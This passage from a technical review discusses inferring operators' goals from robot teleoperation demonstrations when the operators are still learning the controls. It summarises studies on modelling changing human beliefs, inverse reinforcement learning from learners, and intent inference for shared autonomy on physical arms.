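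Estimating β also doesn't correct an error that a wrong goal happens to explain. The learner in the spilled-cup illustration that wrongly thought all five outcomes were possible would still favor the wrong goal. "Keep upright" fits best if the person chooses at random (β = 0), which gives the 75% spill a probability of 20%. "Spill" fits best at a β of about 2.3, which gives it a probability of 26%. After ten identical demonstrations, the odds favor "spill" by about 14 to 1, which is far less extreme than with β fixed at 5.

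### Operators who learn while recording

Reddy and colleagues assume that the operator's internal model stays the same, which they consider reasonable for someone who has practiced with a system and still finds it unintuitive. It is a poor assumption for a beginner, whose beliefs may change from one attempt to the next.

Suppose an operator wants to move the gripper 6 cm each time. One unit of push moves it 2 cm, but the operator first believes it moves 4 cm, then 3 cm, then 2.5 cm.

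| Attempt | Believed movement per unit | Push | Actual movement | Goal inferred if the first belief is kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 cm | 1.5 units | 3 cm | 6 cm |
| 2 | 3 cm | 2 units | 4 cm | 8 cm |
| 3 | 2.5 cm | 2.4 units | 4.8 cm | 9.6 cm |

A learner that ignores the operator's beliefs infers goals of 3, 4 and 4.8 cm. One that calibrates only before the first attempt gets the first goal right, but by the third attempt it is further off than the learner that ignores beliefs, because it keeps correcting for a misunderstanding that the operator has mostly overcome. Only a learner that tracks how the operator's beliefs change infers 6 cm every time.

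Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, estimate how the internal model changes. They treat the operator's next belief as a function of their first belief and everything they have done and observed since:

θ_{t+1} = f(θ_0, x_0, …, x_{t+1}, u_0, …, u_t)

θ is the belief, x is the robot's state and u is the operator's input. A neural network represents f and is trained to maximize the probability of the inputs people gave while learning. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers assume that the robot responds linearly and that people weigh effort against squared distance from their target. In simulations where the beliefs were known, the network's estimates of them improved as it fit the actions better.

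In a user study, participants steered a real seven-joint arm to four points on a table by moving an index finger in front of a webcam. The software biased the arm in one direction, and participants had to learn this bias. The researchers trained the network on data from 12 people, then used it to plan how the robot should teach ten others. In the teaching version, the robot blended its own commands equally with the person's and exaggerated the bias at first so that the person would notice it sooner.

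Participants' inputs were closer to optimal with teaching than without it (p = 0.001), although they did not feel they had learned faster or understood the robot better. Each condition had three demonstrations of about a minute each, which may have been too short for them to notice the improvement. A model of human learning can therefore be accurate enough to be useful on a real arm. But all participants aimed for the same known points, so the study didn't test whether the model helps a learner infer goals. The network also represented an average person, and all the participants had technical backgrounds.

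*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) found evidence that treating a demonstrator as fixed when they are still learning makes reward inference worse. In most cases, modeling them as a learner was enough for good results, even with the wrong settings for how they learn. In several domains, demonstrators who were learning were more informative than those who weren't, because their behavior could distinguish between rewards that a fixed demonstrator's behavior could not. For example, an operator who tips the cup, stops and tries a different grip gives evidence that they mind spilling, which an expert who never spills can't give.

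Other methods infer the reward from the direction in which behavior changes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) looks for the reward that would explain each update to a learner's policy. It assumes the observer can see the policy's parameters, which is possible when the learner is software but not when it is a person. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) instead estimates the changing policy from a small number of recordings made at different times. Such recordings are closer to what a robot gets from a new operator, as long as the dataset keeps the order of the attempts.

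These methods assume that behavior moves toward what the learner wants, but a newcomer's behavior can also move toward what is easy on the device. If an operator gives up on keeping the cup level after several failures and starts carrying it quickly instead, the trend in the recordings points away from their original goal. Short calibration tasks before, during and after a recording session would show whether the operator's understanding of the controls was still changing when their behavior changed.

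### Recent tests on real arms

Several recent studies have tested intent inference on physical robots, mostly for assistance, where the software tries to predict what the operator is about to do and helps them do it. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), 18 people steered a seven-joint arm with a gamepad's joystick, switching between horizontal and vertical movement. The researchers compared unassisted control with two kinds of assistance. One received a list of possible goals, which in some tests was incomplete or inaccurate, and the other had to find the goals with a camera. An incomplete list creates the problem Bobu and colleagues studied, except that the missing item is an object to reach for rather than a preference about how to move.

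*GUIDER* (2026) evaluates an inference method by replaying recorded teleoperation of a real robot, after tests in simulation. Replay lets researchers compare methods on the same inputs, but it can't show how operators would change their behavior in response to the robot's help. For example, an operator who expects correction may steer less carefully.

Wrong guesses can also make people less willing to use such a system. In *Casper* (2025), which uses vision-language models to infer what an operator wants, participants said they felt frustrated and lost trust when the assistance made errors. They also found full manual control slow and demanding.

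When a robot assists an operator, the operator can see a wrong guess and resist it. A learner that infers a reward function from stored demonstrations gets no such correction, so its mistake may not become visible until the robot acts on it. It is also easier to notice a robot reaching for the wrong cup than one carrying the right cup at an angle the operator didn't want. Good results in recognizing an operator's next target are therefore only indirect evidence that a robot can infer a newcomer's preferences from their first recordings.
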